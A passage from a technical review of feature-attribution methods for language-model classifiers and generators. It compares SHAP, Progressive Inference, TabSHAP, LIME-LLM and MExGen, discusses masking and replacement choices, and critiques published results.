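Such a head can be small: the one in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) adds 1,024 weights to Qwen3-0.6B. It has a single output, which scores each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question in turn. After training, the procedure from the sentiment notebook still applies. One new source of error is padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length. Altered copies often differ in length, and if the code reads the head's output at a padding token, the attributions are wrong.

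A head also requires access to the model's internal representations, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used one only on models with open weights. Scoring label tokens needs only the next-token probabilities. The prompt describes the task, lists the options as single characters such as "A" and "B", and ends where the answer should begin. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, converts the model's raw scores at that position into class probabilities:

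$$p(y_k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(v_{a_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v_{a_j})}$$

where v is the raw score of a token and a_k is the token that stands for label k. With two labels, the log-odds of "A" are simply the difference between the two raw scores, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. The attributions therefore explain why the model favours "A" over "B", but not whether it would have answered with a letter at all. Suppose the full prompt gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20. The formula returns 0.75 for "A". If a masked copy gives them 0.0006 and 0.0002, it returns 0.75 again, although the model is now very unlikely to produce either letter. Checking the labels' combined probability on the masked copies would reveal this.

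Labels such as "very good" and "very bad" can start with the same token, in which case the first token doesn't distinguish them. *Koa-decision* (2026) solves this by giving each class its own special token and fine-tuning the model to produce it. The training varies which token stands for which class, so the model has to rely on the class descriptions in the prompt. An explainer would have to leave those descriptions unmasked. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) notes that the prediction can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the labels. Users can check for this by reversing the list and explaining the same text again.

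Prompts of this kind already work with standard attribution methods. *Learning to Explain* (2025) applied SHAP and three other methods to four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts instructed the models to answer only with "A" or "B", or with a number from 1 to 4.

### Progressive Inference

SHAP treats a decoder-only classifier like any other classifier and ignores its one-way attention. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) uses this attention to save computation. A classification head normally works on the last token, but it can also produce class scores at every earlier position. Each score depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it equals the score the model would give if the text ended there. A single pass over a text of n tokens therefore yields predictions for n prefixes.

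The single-pass version takes the difference between neighbouring predictions:

$$\phi_i = p_i^c - p_{i-1}^c$$

Here p_i^c is the raw score for class c after token i. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the attributions add up to the final score minus the score before any text. The method therefore has the same additivity as SHAP.

In the "not good" example, the log-odds of "positive" start at 0, fall to −0.5 after "not" and reach −1.5 after "good". The single-pass attributions are therefore −0.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good", whereas the Shapley values are −2.0 and +0.5. Both pairs sum to −1.5, but the single-pass method gives "good" a negative score because it uses only the reading order, while Shapley values average over both orders. A word that completes a phrase gets the whole effect of the combination. The single-pass attributions correctly describe how the prediction changes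 as the text gets longer, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the model treats "good" as a negative word.

The multi-pass version covers other subsets by masking some words before each pass. An ordinary pass over "not good" gives the scores for "not" and "not good". Assuming that masking a word has the same effect as removing it, a second pass with "not" masked gives the score for the empty text at the first position and the score for "good" alone at the second. KernelSHAP's regression turns these four scores into −2.0 and +0.5.

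Longer texts require sampling. Suppose a text has six words and a mask keeps words 1, 3 and 4. The pass gives scores for the subsets {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. If words 5 and 6 stay visible, the same pass also gives scores for {1, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The method therefore always keeps all the words after the last one the mask selects.

The drawback is that prefixes are a skewed sample, with early words in far more of them than late words. For the regression to approximate Shapley values, subsets of i out of n words should occur with a probability proportional to 1/(i(n−i)), and all subsets of the same size should be equally likely. For four words, this means that 4/11 of the subsets have one word, 3/11 have two and 4/11 have three. Kariyappa and colleagues choose their masks so that the resulting prefixes come close to these proportions. They group subsets by size and by the position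 of the last word, and calculate how often a mask from each group produces a prefix in each other group. They then solve

$$P'=\arg\min_{P'}\,\bigl|P'P^{\dagger}-P^{*}\bigr|\quad\text{subject to }P'_{ij}\ge 0$$

where P′ contains the probabilities of the masks, P† is the matrix of the calculated frequencies and P* contains the target proportions. If the match is imperfect, the regression corrects for it by weighting each subset by its target probability divided by its actual one.

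### Results and limits of Progressive Inference

Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used models fine-tuned for seven classification tasks and explained 500 examples from each task, with either words or sentences as the features. KernelSHAP and multi-pass Progressive Inference could each use 2n passes for a text with n features, so 40 for a sentence split into 20 words. The other baselines included integrated gradients, two further gradient-based methods and the attention weights of the last layer.

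The main test, called the activation study, starts from a fully masked text and restores the features one by one, beginning with the one that has the most positive attribution. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so a high value means the explanation ranked the supporting features near the top. The inverse study begins with the most negative attribution, so a low value is better.

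| Task | Activation: single-pass | Activation: KernelSHAP | Activation: multi-pass | Inverse: single-pass | Inverse: KernelSHAP | Inverse: multi-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.613 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.946 | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.431 |
| News topics | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.596 |
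| Financial tweets | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.706 | 0.709 | 0.684 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.887 | 0.429 | 0.348 | 0.273 |
| Emotion in tweets | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.214 |
| Factual consistency | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.921 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.355 |

Multi-pass Progressive Inference beat every baseline on every task in both studies, but some of its leads are small. In the activation study, its 95 percent confidence interval overlaps with KernelSHAP's on IMDB and the financial tweets. The paper's most striking number, a 57.5 percent reduction on the emotion task in the inverse study, is a miscalculation. The score falls from 0.337 to 0.214, a reduction of 36.5 percent.

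The single-pass version needs almost no extra computation, yet it beat KernelSHAP on news topics and factual consistency in both studies. This was probably due more to KernelSHAP having so few samples than to any merit in reading order. The elaborate choice of masks mattered little. When Kariyappa and colleagues drew masks directly from the Shapley proportions, the activation scores barely changed, and they rose slightly on two of the seven tasks. Most of the advantage over KernelSHAP therefore seems to come from getting several subsets out of each pass.

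The evaluations in both studies, like deletion tests, favour methods that work by masking. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes masked texts are valid inputs. They also say that multi-pass attributions differ from true SHAP values because subsets from the same pass are correlated, and because the prediction at an early position may not match the prediction on a full-length text with its later words masked.

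The order of the prompt's parts also matters. For the factual-consistency task, which asks whether a document supports an assertion, the researchers put the assertion first. With the document first, most prefixes would have contained part of the document and no assertion to check against it. For similar reasons, the method doesn't transfer easily to prompts that use label tokens such as "A" and "B". In the middle of a review, the model's next-token scores reflect how the review might continue, and those letters have no special role yet.

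Later work casts doubt on the predictions made after only a few tokens. Maystre and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on the last token alone and then tested it on prefixes. On news topics, its accuracy was 94.8 percent with the full text but 54.4 percent after four tokens. On a medical dataset with 23 or fewer classes, its accuracy after four tokens was 16.7 percent, barely above the 16.0 percent achieved by always choosing the most common class. Four tokens often contain too little information for any classifier, but training on prefixes as well raised the four-token accuracies to 81.4 and 33.7 percent without reducing accuracy on full texts. With a standard head, the first few single-pass attributions therefore partly reflect a lack of training on short prefixes.

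Training on prefixes would change what the attributions mean, though. The training method in that experiment pushes each prediction towards the average of the predictions that could follow it. If most texts that start with "not" are negative, the score drops at "not", and the attribution to "not" includes the expected effect of words that haven't appeared yet. Maystre and colleagues were interested in accuracy and didn't test attributions.

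In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used Progressive Inference as a baseline for generated text, which it wasn't designed for. Their inputs combine an irrelevant story with a passage that contains the answer to a question, and a good explanation should give its weight to the passage. Progressive Inference scored between 2.40 and 2.88 on four models, well above integrated gradients, which had negative scores, but below HETA, which scored between 4.25 and 5.10. The scores are harder to interpret than the ranking, because the definition of the score normalises the weights to sum to one, so HETA, whose attributions are never negative, shouldn't be able to exceed 1.

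HETA also scored much higher on Soft-NC, a faithfulness measure that removes each token with a probability equal to its attribution and records how much the output changes. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that Soft-NC favours methods with high average attributions. An explanation with an average attribution of 0.8 removes four times as many tokens as one with an average of 0.2, even if both rank the tokens identically. The paper corrects for this by raising each method's attributions to a power that gives all methods the same average. Without such a correction, the Soft-NC results are weak evidence against Progressive Inference.

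### TabSHAP and tables written as text

Some decoder-only classifiers work on rows of a table instead of prose. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) turn each row into a string such as "age:50 workclass:private" and fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to answer with the label. They use two well-known datasets, one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (48,842 people, 14 features) and one for predicting heart disease (1,025 patients, 13 features).

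In a table, the fields are an obvious choice of features. TabSHAP removes a field's name and value together and leaves the instructions unchanged, so every altered prompt is still a well-formed list with fewer entries. Masking single tokens instead could turn "age:50" into "age:0", which describes a different person. To get class probabilities, TabSHAP takes the ten most likely next tokens, adds up the variants of each label, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescales the totals to sum to one. A label with no variant in the top ten gets zero probability.

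The value function compares whole distributions instead of tracking the probability of one class:

$$v(S)=1-\min\left\{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_S)}{\ln 2},\,1\right\}$$

P_full contains the class probabilities for the complete row, and P_S contains those for a row with only the fields in S. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and has a maximum of ln 2. A v of 1 means the missing fields made no difference.

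With several classes, this captures shifts that a single class probability would miss, but it discards the direction of an effect. Suppose the model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, removing one field raises the first class to 0.7, and removing another lowers it to 0.3. Both removals give a v of about 0.97, so TabSHAP would treat the two fields as equally important, although one counts against the first class and the other supports it. A loan applicant who wants to know what hurt the application would need a signed score.

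TabSHAP's attributions aren't quite Shapley values either. For each field, the method averages v over the sampled subsets that contain the field and subtracts the average over those that don't. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a proxy. TabSHAP draws the subsets uniformly at random, which makes the result closer to a Banzhaf value. As *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) explains, Banzhaf values give every subset of the other features equal weight, while Shapley weights depend on the subset's size. With 14 fields, about 82 percent of all subsets keep between five and nine of them, so TabSHAP mostly compares rows with about half their fields missing. Its last step subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to sum to one. The least important field therefore always gets zero, and the total no longer shows how much the fields changed the prediction.

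The method uses at most 800 subsets of fields per row, including every subset that leaves out exactly one field. The 14 fields have 16,384 subsets, so an exact calculation would take about 20 times as many passes. This would take a lot of compute for a whole dataset but would be feasible for a few important decisions.

To test the rankings, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted up to ten fields in order of importance and tracked the probability of the originally predicted class. That probability fell faster with TabSHAP's order than with a random order or the SHAP ranking from XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. They plot the results as curves but give no summary numbers. XGBoost's ranking is also a weak baseline because it explains a different model. A KernelSHAP ranking for the same language model would have been a harder test of the new value function.

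The language model's and XGBoost's rankings had a correlation of about 0.65 on the income data. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost relied more on numerical features such as weekly working hours. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to what the language model already associates with the words. That is plausible, but they tested only one language model.

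### SHAP values and a model's stated reasons

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to check whether models can describe how they use a feature. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on financial data without fine-tuning. The models predicted bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayment and the expiry of finance professionals' licences in Hong Kong. Each model wrote a probability as a number instead of choosing a label token, and SHAP explained that number. This method works even when an API returns only text, but the model must generate an answer for each altered row.

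SHAP replaced hidden features with values from five representative rows, so the model always received a complete row. Its attribution for income, for example, therefore measures the effect of the row's income compared with typical incomes, while TabSHAP's measures the effect of giving the model the income at all.

For each numerical feature, the researchers calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. They also asked the model to say, with or without a brief reason, whether the feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. The table gives the average agreement between the two over the three tasks. It also shows how well each model predicted the outcomes, measured as the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative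 one.

| Model | Agreement, no reason requested | Agreement, reason requested | Ranking accuracy (chance: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.551 |

Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. Asking for a reason raised average agreement for all four models, though it fell in four of the twelve model-task combinations. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models can't identify a feature's impact on classification, and suggest that the answers reflect associations with feature names such as "profit" or "liabilities".

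Two problems weaken the evidence for poor self-knowledge. The models were asked what impact the feature would have on "the classification task", which they could reasonably have taken as a question about companies and borrowers instead of their own predictions. A model might know that debt raises the risk of bankruptcy and still fail to use this in its estimate. Llama and Qwen also predicted the outcomes barely better than chance, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to describe. These are small models from 2024, and larger current ones might be better at both predicting the outcomes and describing their own behaviour.

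The experiment required a lot of computation. AlMarri and colleagues explained 250 rows per task and estimate 440 model calls per row, or 1.32 million in total. For that estimate, they assume about M + 1 masked rows for each random order of M features. When they set the budget for model calls, however, they assume roughly 2M masked rows, which would bring the total to around 2.5 million.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment on the loan data, comparing three language models with LightGBM, another classifier built from decision trees. LightGBM, which was trained on the data, reached a ranking accuracy of 0.73, against 0.67 for Gemma, the best language model. Gemma's own explanation was that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values suggested the opposite at high ratios.

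The largest difference in feature importance was for the loan's credit grade, with 0.079 for Gemma and 0.013 for LightGBM. But the data also contain a sub-grade, such as A1 or G5, which includes the grade, and its importance was higher for LightGBM (0.062) than for Gemma (0.046). The two models may be using much the same information from different columns. Treating grade and sub-grade as a single feature would show whether its importance differs between the models.

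## Removing words without breaking the text: LIME-LLM

Unlike a table row with a missing field, a sentence with a missing word is often no longer well-formed. SHAP and LIME have to run the model on hundreds of such fragments, and its output for each one reflects both the loss of the word and the strangeness of what remains. Researchers call inputs that differ from a model's training data out-of-distribution. LIME-LLM, a variant of LIME from January 2026, tries to avoid such inputs by having a language model fill the gaps with other words.

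### What each replacement compares

An attribution compares the original text with an altered one, so the replacement determines what the number means. Suppose an explainer hides "dull plot" in "A dull plot ruined the film", and every word, "..." and special marker is one token:

| Replacement | What the model receives | Tokens | Position of "ruined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A dull plot ruined the film | 6 | 4 |
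| deletion | A ruined the film | 4 | 2 |
| "...", merged | A ... ruined the film | 5 | 3 |
| unknown or padding token | A [blank] [blank] ruined the film | 6 | 4 |
| attention masking | the original, but no other token can attend to "dull plot" | 6 | 4 |
| fluent rewriting | A sudden storm ruined the film | 6 | 4 |

Deletion joins words that were apart in the original text, here "A" and "ruined". It can also remove part of a word. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "sp" and "ending", so that deleting the first token leaves a different word. For most decoder-only models, SHAP replaces removed text with "...", which at least occurs in ordinary writing, but it adds information because it suggests a pause or an omission.

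Replacing a word with an unknown or padding token preserves the positions of the other words, but the model then has to process padding, which it normally ignores. Attention masking, which *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses to test attributions, also keeps every position and avoids tokenizing the text again. However, it leaves a gap in the sequence that ordinary training text doesn't contain.

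Fluent rewriting produces a normal sentence, but the attribution depends on the replacement words, as with Captum's substitute towns. Replacing "dull plot" with "weak script" rather than "sudden storm" would hardly change the score, so "dull plot" would look unimportant.

One way to define absence without choosing a particular substitute is to treat the word as unknown. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and asks how probable the response r would be without the information from one prompt token. By the rules of probability, this is an average over all the words w that could fill position i:

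$$P(r\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{w}P(w\mid x_{-i})\,P(r\mid x_{-i},w)$$

Here x₋ᵢ is the prompt without its i-th token. A decoder-only model doesn't output this average, because it always predicts the next token from a complete sequence of earlier tokens. Fluent rewriting can be seen as a way to roughly estimate the average from a few values of w.

### Decoder-only models and missing mask tokens

Most decoder-only models have no equivalent of BERT's mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point when describing a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position and so has a trained representation of missing information. Models that only predict the next token never learn to treat a padding token or a row of zeros as missing information.

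Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters for Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model from Google. They compared a version fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences with the general instruction-following version. For each, they calculated how improbable the model found 200 original sentences, and they counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of the originals. They replaced 10 to 50 percent of the tokens, selected by one of three attribution methods, including KernelSHAP. The ranges below cover all three methods:

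| Replacement | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned | Out-of-distribution, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| attention masking | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| rewriting by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the instruction-following model, only rewriting kept most sentences within the normal range for all three attribution methods. Deletion did so for two methods but not for KernelSHAP, where 81.4 percent of sentences fell outside that range. The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes the model less sensitive to damaged text, but also note that it erodes the general knowledge of language needed to recognise such text. The model may therefore have become worse at detecting damaged text without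 becoming any better at handling it.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The Gemma results make that hard to believe for a model that was never trained on the token.

Results for GPT-2 support this. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and counted how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20 percent. Explanations based on attention weights did better than the random selection in 59.8 percent of comparisons with deletion, 12.9 percent with unknown tokens, and 13.4 percent with padding tokens. The two special tokens may have given such similar results because GPT-2's tokenizer uses its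 end-of-text marker as the unknown token, and programmers usually reuse that marker for padding. The marker signals the start of a new document, so it is a poor substitute for a blank.

### Encoders share part of the problem

A mask token doesn't fully protect encoders either. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider fine-tuning BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explaining a prediction by masking the word. Every explanation relies on the score for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. That score depends largely on the model's initial settings and the random seed, which a reader wouldn't expect an explanation to reflect.

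The same paper compares five replacements for removed tokens on BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder with similar pretraining. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Each replacement hid the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the replacement, not the lost information. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and attention masking. Replacing token embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than the mask token did for BERT on film-review sentences, and deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did for RoBERTa.

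LIME's samples lack about half the words on average, which makes them particularly hard to classify. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one token reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 points on three datasets, while LIME's deletions reduced it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that drop is legitimate, since a human would also do worse with half the words missing.

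Hase and colleagues address this by also training the classifier on masked text. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but with 50 to 95 percent of its tokens removed. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements, while accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. The same training should be possible for a decoder-only classifier. But it produces a new model, so it can't be used to explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

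### How LIME-LLM builds an explanation

LIME-LLM leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces LIME's deletions with rewriting. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriting model. The method works as follows:

1. Choose 20 different masks, each of which marks every word of the sentence as kept or open to change.
2. Have the rewriting model write exactly one new sentence per mask. It must copy the kept words verbatim and fill the other slots with something else.
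3. For half of the sentences, ask for words that preserve the classifier's predicted label. For the other half, ask for words that push the prediction towards a different label.
4. Run the classifier on all 20 sentences.
5. Weight each sentence by its similarity to the original. The weight is the average of two cosine similarities, one based on shared words and one based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers.
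6. Fit a weighted linear function to the classifier's scores, as in LIME, with a penalty on its coefficients.

In the example sentence, a label-preserving mask might let the rewriting model replace "plot", producing "A dull script ruined the film". A label-changing mask might let it replace "dull" and "ruined", producing "A clever plot lifted the film". For label-changing sentences, the method favors replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them. Without that rule, the model might replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the prediction unchanged. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) had found that language models often write natural-sounding alternatives that don't change a BERT classifier's output.

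One call to the rewriting model produces all 20 sentences. Explaining 150 texts took about 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase the whole sentence freely, needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours for the same texts.

### Results on BERT classifiers

All the explained models were BERT classifiers, which are encoders. Mihaila and colleagues used Claude, a text generator, only to write the altered sentences. They tested 50 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They included only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

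The main score is the chance that a word that human annotators marked as important gets a higher attribution than an unmarked word, so random attributions would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
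| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets. The advertised improvement of 34 to 135 percent is over LIME, while the improvement over SHAP is 10 to 29 percent. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are correct, SHAP and integrated gradients beat LIME-LLM on the film reviews. With 50 texts per dataset, small gaps such as 0.681 against 0.665 could be due to chance.

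LIME's scores look suspicious. A method without a signal should score about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences, which means it consistently ranked the marked words near the bottom. Mihaila and colleagues blame broken sentences that carry no signal, which would not explain a score so far below 0.5. One possible cause is that LIME's software explains class 1 by default, which is usually "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. Explaining those classes would reverse the ranking on CoLA, HateXplain and half of the film reviews in SST-2, which fits the pattern of scores. If this is what happened, LIME's corrected score on ungrammatical sentences would be about 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's.

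A larger limitation is that an explanation can agree with annotators without being faithful to the model, as LIME's results in *ERASER* showed. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two properties on three decoder-only models and found essentially no correlation. An explanation method that queries Claude could score well by reproducing what people consider important, whether or not BERT's predictions depend on those words.

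### What the rewriting model contributes

The main objection to fluent rewriting is that the rewriting model's assumptions affect the explanation. Suppose a classifier's score doesn't depend on "dull" but depends strongly on "clever". When LIME-LLM replaces "dull" with "clever", the score changes, and the regression attributes the change to "dull". Deleting "dull" would have left the score unchanged.

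The instructions about labels add to this problem. Words that are open mainly in the label-preserving sentences tend to get attributions near zero, while those open in the label-changing sentences tend to get large ones. The initial guess about which words matter therefore influences the result. With only 20 sentences and often about as many words, there is little data to correct a wrong guess.

Pham and colleagues found a related flaw in input marginalization, an earlier method that estimates the average in the formula above with words suggested by BERT. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997 given the other two words. The original text therefore makes up almost the entire average, so the attribution for "hot" is close to zero for any classifier. It stayed close to zero even when they randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer. Excluding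 the original word doesn't help, because the alternatives are implausible and make the text unnatural again.

A free paraphrase can also change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, and a regression on individual words can't separate their effects. LIME-LLM addresses this by keeping every unmasked word verbatim, so the wording changes only in the masked slots. Its lead over LLiMe on film reviews and ungrammatical sentences supports this approach. The comparison on hateful posts is weak, because LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of them, probably due to safety filters. Keeping the other words fixed doesn't help when a mask opens several slots, since the new words can still interact.

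Mihaila and colleagues also swapped the rewriting model, which tests how much its assumptions matter. With the same classifiers, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 with Claude to 0.578 with GPT-4.1, well below integrated gradients. On hateful posts, it ranged from 0.550 with GPT-4.1 to 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. LIME-LLM still beat standard LIME in every case, as the researchers emphasise, but an explanation of BERT shouldn't depend this much on which model rewrites the sentences.

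Fluency alone may not explain LIME-LLM's gains. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's samples, without any instructions about labels, agreement with human annotators didn't improve, though the explanations got slightly better at identifying words whose removal made a retrained classifier perform worse. LIME-LLM's higher agreement with humans could come largely from telling Claude which label to aim for. An ablation without those instructions would test this.

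### Evidence from decoder-only models

Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested LIME-LLM on generative models. The method needs only class scores, so it should run on a decoder-only classifier without changes. For a free-text answer, the user would also have to specify a competing answer as the target for the label-changing sentences.

*ReAGent* (2024) did apply fluent replacement to decoder-only models. It explains generated text by replacing prompt tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa and updating the attributions step by step. On a 354-million-parameter GPT-2, this took 244 steps on average, compared with 4,041 for random replacement tokens. RoBERTa's suggestions scored better on one faithfulness measure (2.36 against 1.95) but much worse on Soft-NC (2.27 against 5.58). Because Soft-NC scores tend to be higher when average attributions are high, the experiment doesn't establish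 which replacement is more faithful.

The choice of replacement can also change whether an explanation appears better than a random one. In their main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven decoder-only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attributions from attention weights and gradients instead of SHAP or LIME. They either deleted the low-ranked tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. For Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based explanations beat random ones 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with substitute tokens. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching the replacement method moved the result across the 55 percent threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence.

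Some comparisons are more stable. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which introduces a family of gradient-based attributions, repeats its evaluation with padding tokens instead of zeros as replacements. On Llama and Qwen, its methods kept the same ranking relative to the baselines. But both replacements are unnatural, so fluent text might still give a different ranking.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested KernelSHAP directly, and the result is discouraging. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and had another model rewrite them until the fine-tuned Gemma changed its prediction, masking up to 50 percent of the tokens. On film-review sentences, KernelSHAP's ranking required masking 44 to 46 percent of the tokens, the same as a random ranking, while a simple gradient method required 32 to 35 percent. The cause might be that KernelSHAP's own samples are unnatural or that there were too few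 of them.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's output instead of the text, because masking can push predictions towards one class regardless of content. For example, a model might choose answer "A" for a quarter of complete exam questions but for half of the masked ones. They measure this shift as the divergence between the two sets of class frequencies, where zero means no shift. For Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS" gave 0.161 and 0.189. Deletion gave 0.150 and 0.259, and attention masking gave 0.027 and 0.140.

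The correction, MCal, transforms the class scores z into Wz + b. It learns W and b from pairs of complete and masked texts, so that the corrected prediction on a masked text matches the original prediction on the complete one. This reduced the shift to 0.001 and 0.009. MCal also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations, but that experiment used brain scans, so its benefit for text explanations is less certain. Its weight matrix grows with the square of the number of classes, so MCal suits a choice among four answers much better than a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

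For free text, a user can still run the explainer twice with different replacements, such as "..." and a fluent substitute. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacements when testing explanations, and doing so also makes sense when producing them. If a word ranks high in both runs, its rank is unlikely to be the result of one kind of damaged text. If it ranks high in only one, the user should look at the altered sentences before drawing a conclusion about the model.

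## Explaining a whole generated answer: MExGen

SHAP and LIME need a number to track as the input text changes. For a generated answer, the SHAP library tracks one number per token, but someone who asks why a model wrote a summary usually wants one explanation for the whole summary. MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models) adapts both methods to provide one. It converts the answer into a single number and scores the input's sentences, phrases and words instead of its tokens.

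### The trouble with one attribution per output token

For a 500-token article and a 30-token summary, the SHAP library's table contains 15,000 attributions. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, object that such tables break words into fragments with separate scores and give no account of the answer as a whole. (ICX360 is the IBM toolkit that now contains MExGen.)

The attributions for a single output token are also easy to misread. Some tools assign attribution to the words the model has already generated as well as to the prompt. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this with integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, and the question received 25 percent. If a summary contains an invented fact and most of the attribution for it goes to the preceding words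 of the summary, a user might conclude that the source document played no part. But the document may have led the model to write those words. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

The SHAP library avoids the fallacy by attributing the output only to the prompt, but its attributions for late tokens leave out the prompt's influence through earlier generated tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which includes the influence of earlier generated text on later text. In one set of 40 faithfulness tests, CAGE beat ordinary attributions every time, by 11 percent on average.

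### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

One way to get a single number is to rescore the original answer after each change to the prompt and add up its tokens' log-probabilities, as Captum and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) do. The alternative is to have the model generate a new answer to each altered prompt and compare it with the original. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) describes an extension of LIME, called gSMILE, that works this way. Nguyen points out that the two approaches measure different things.

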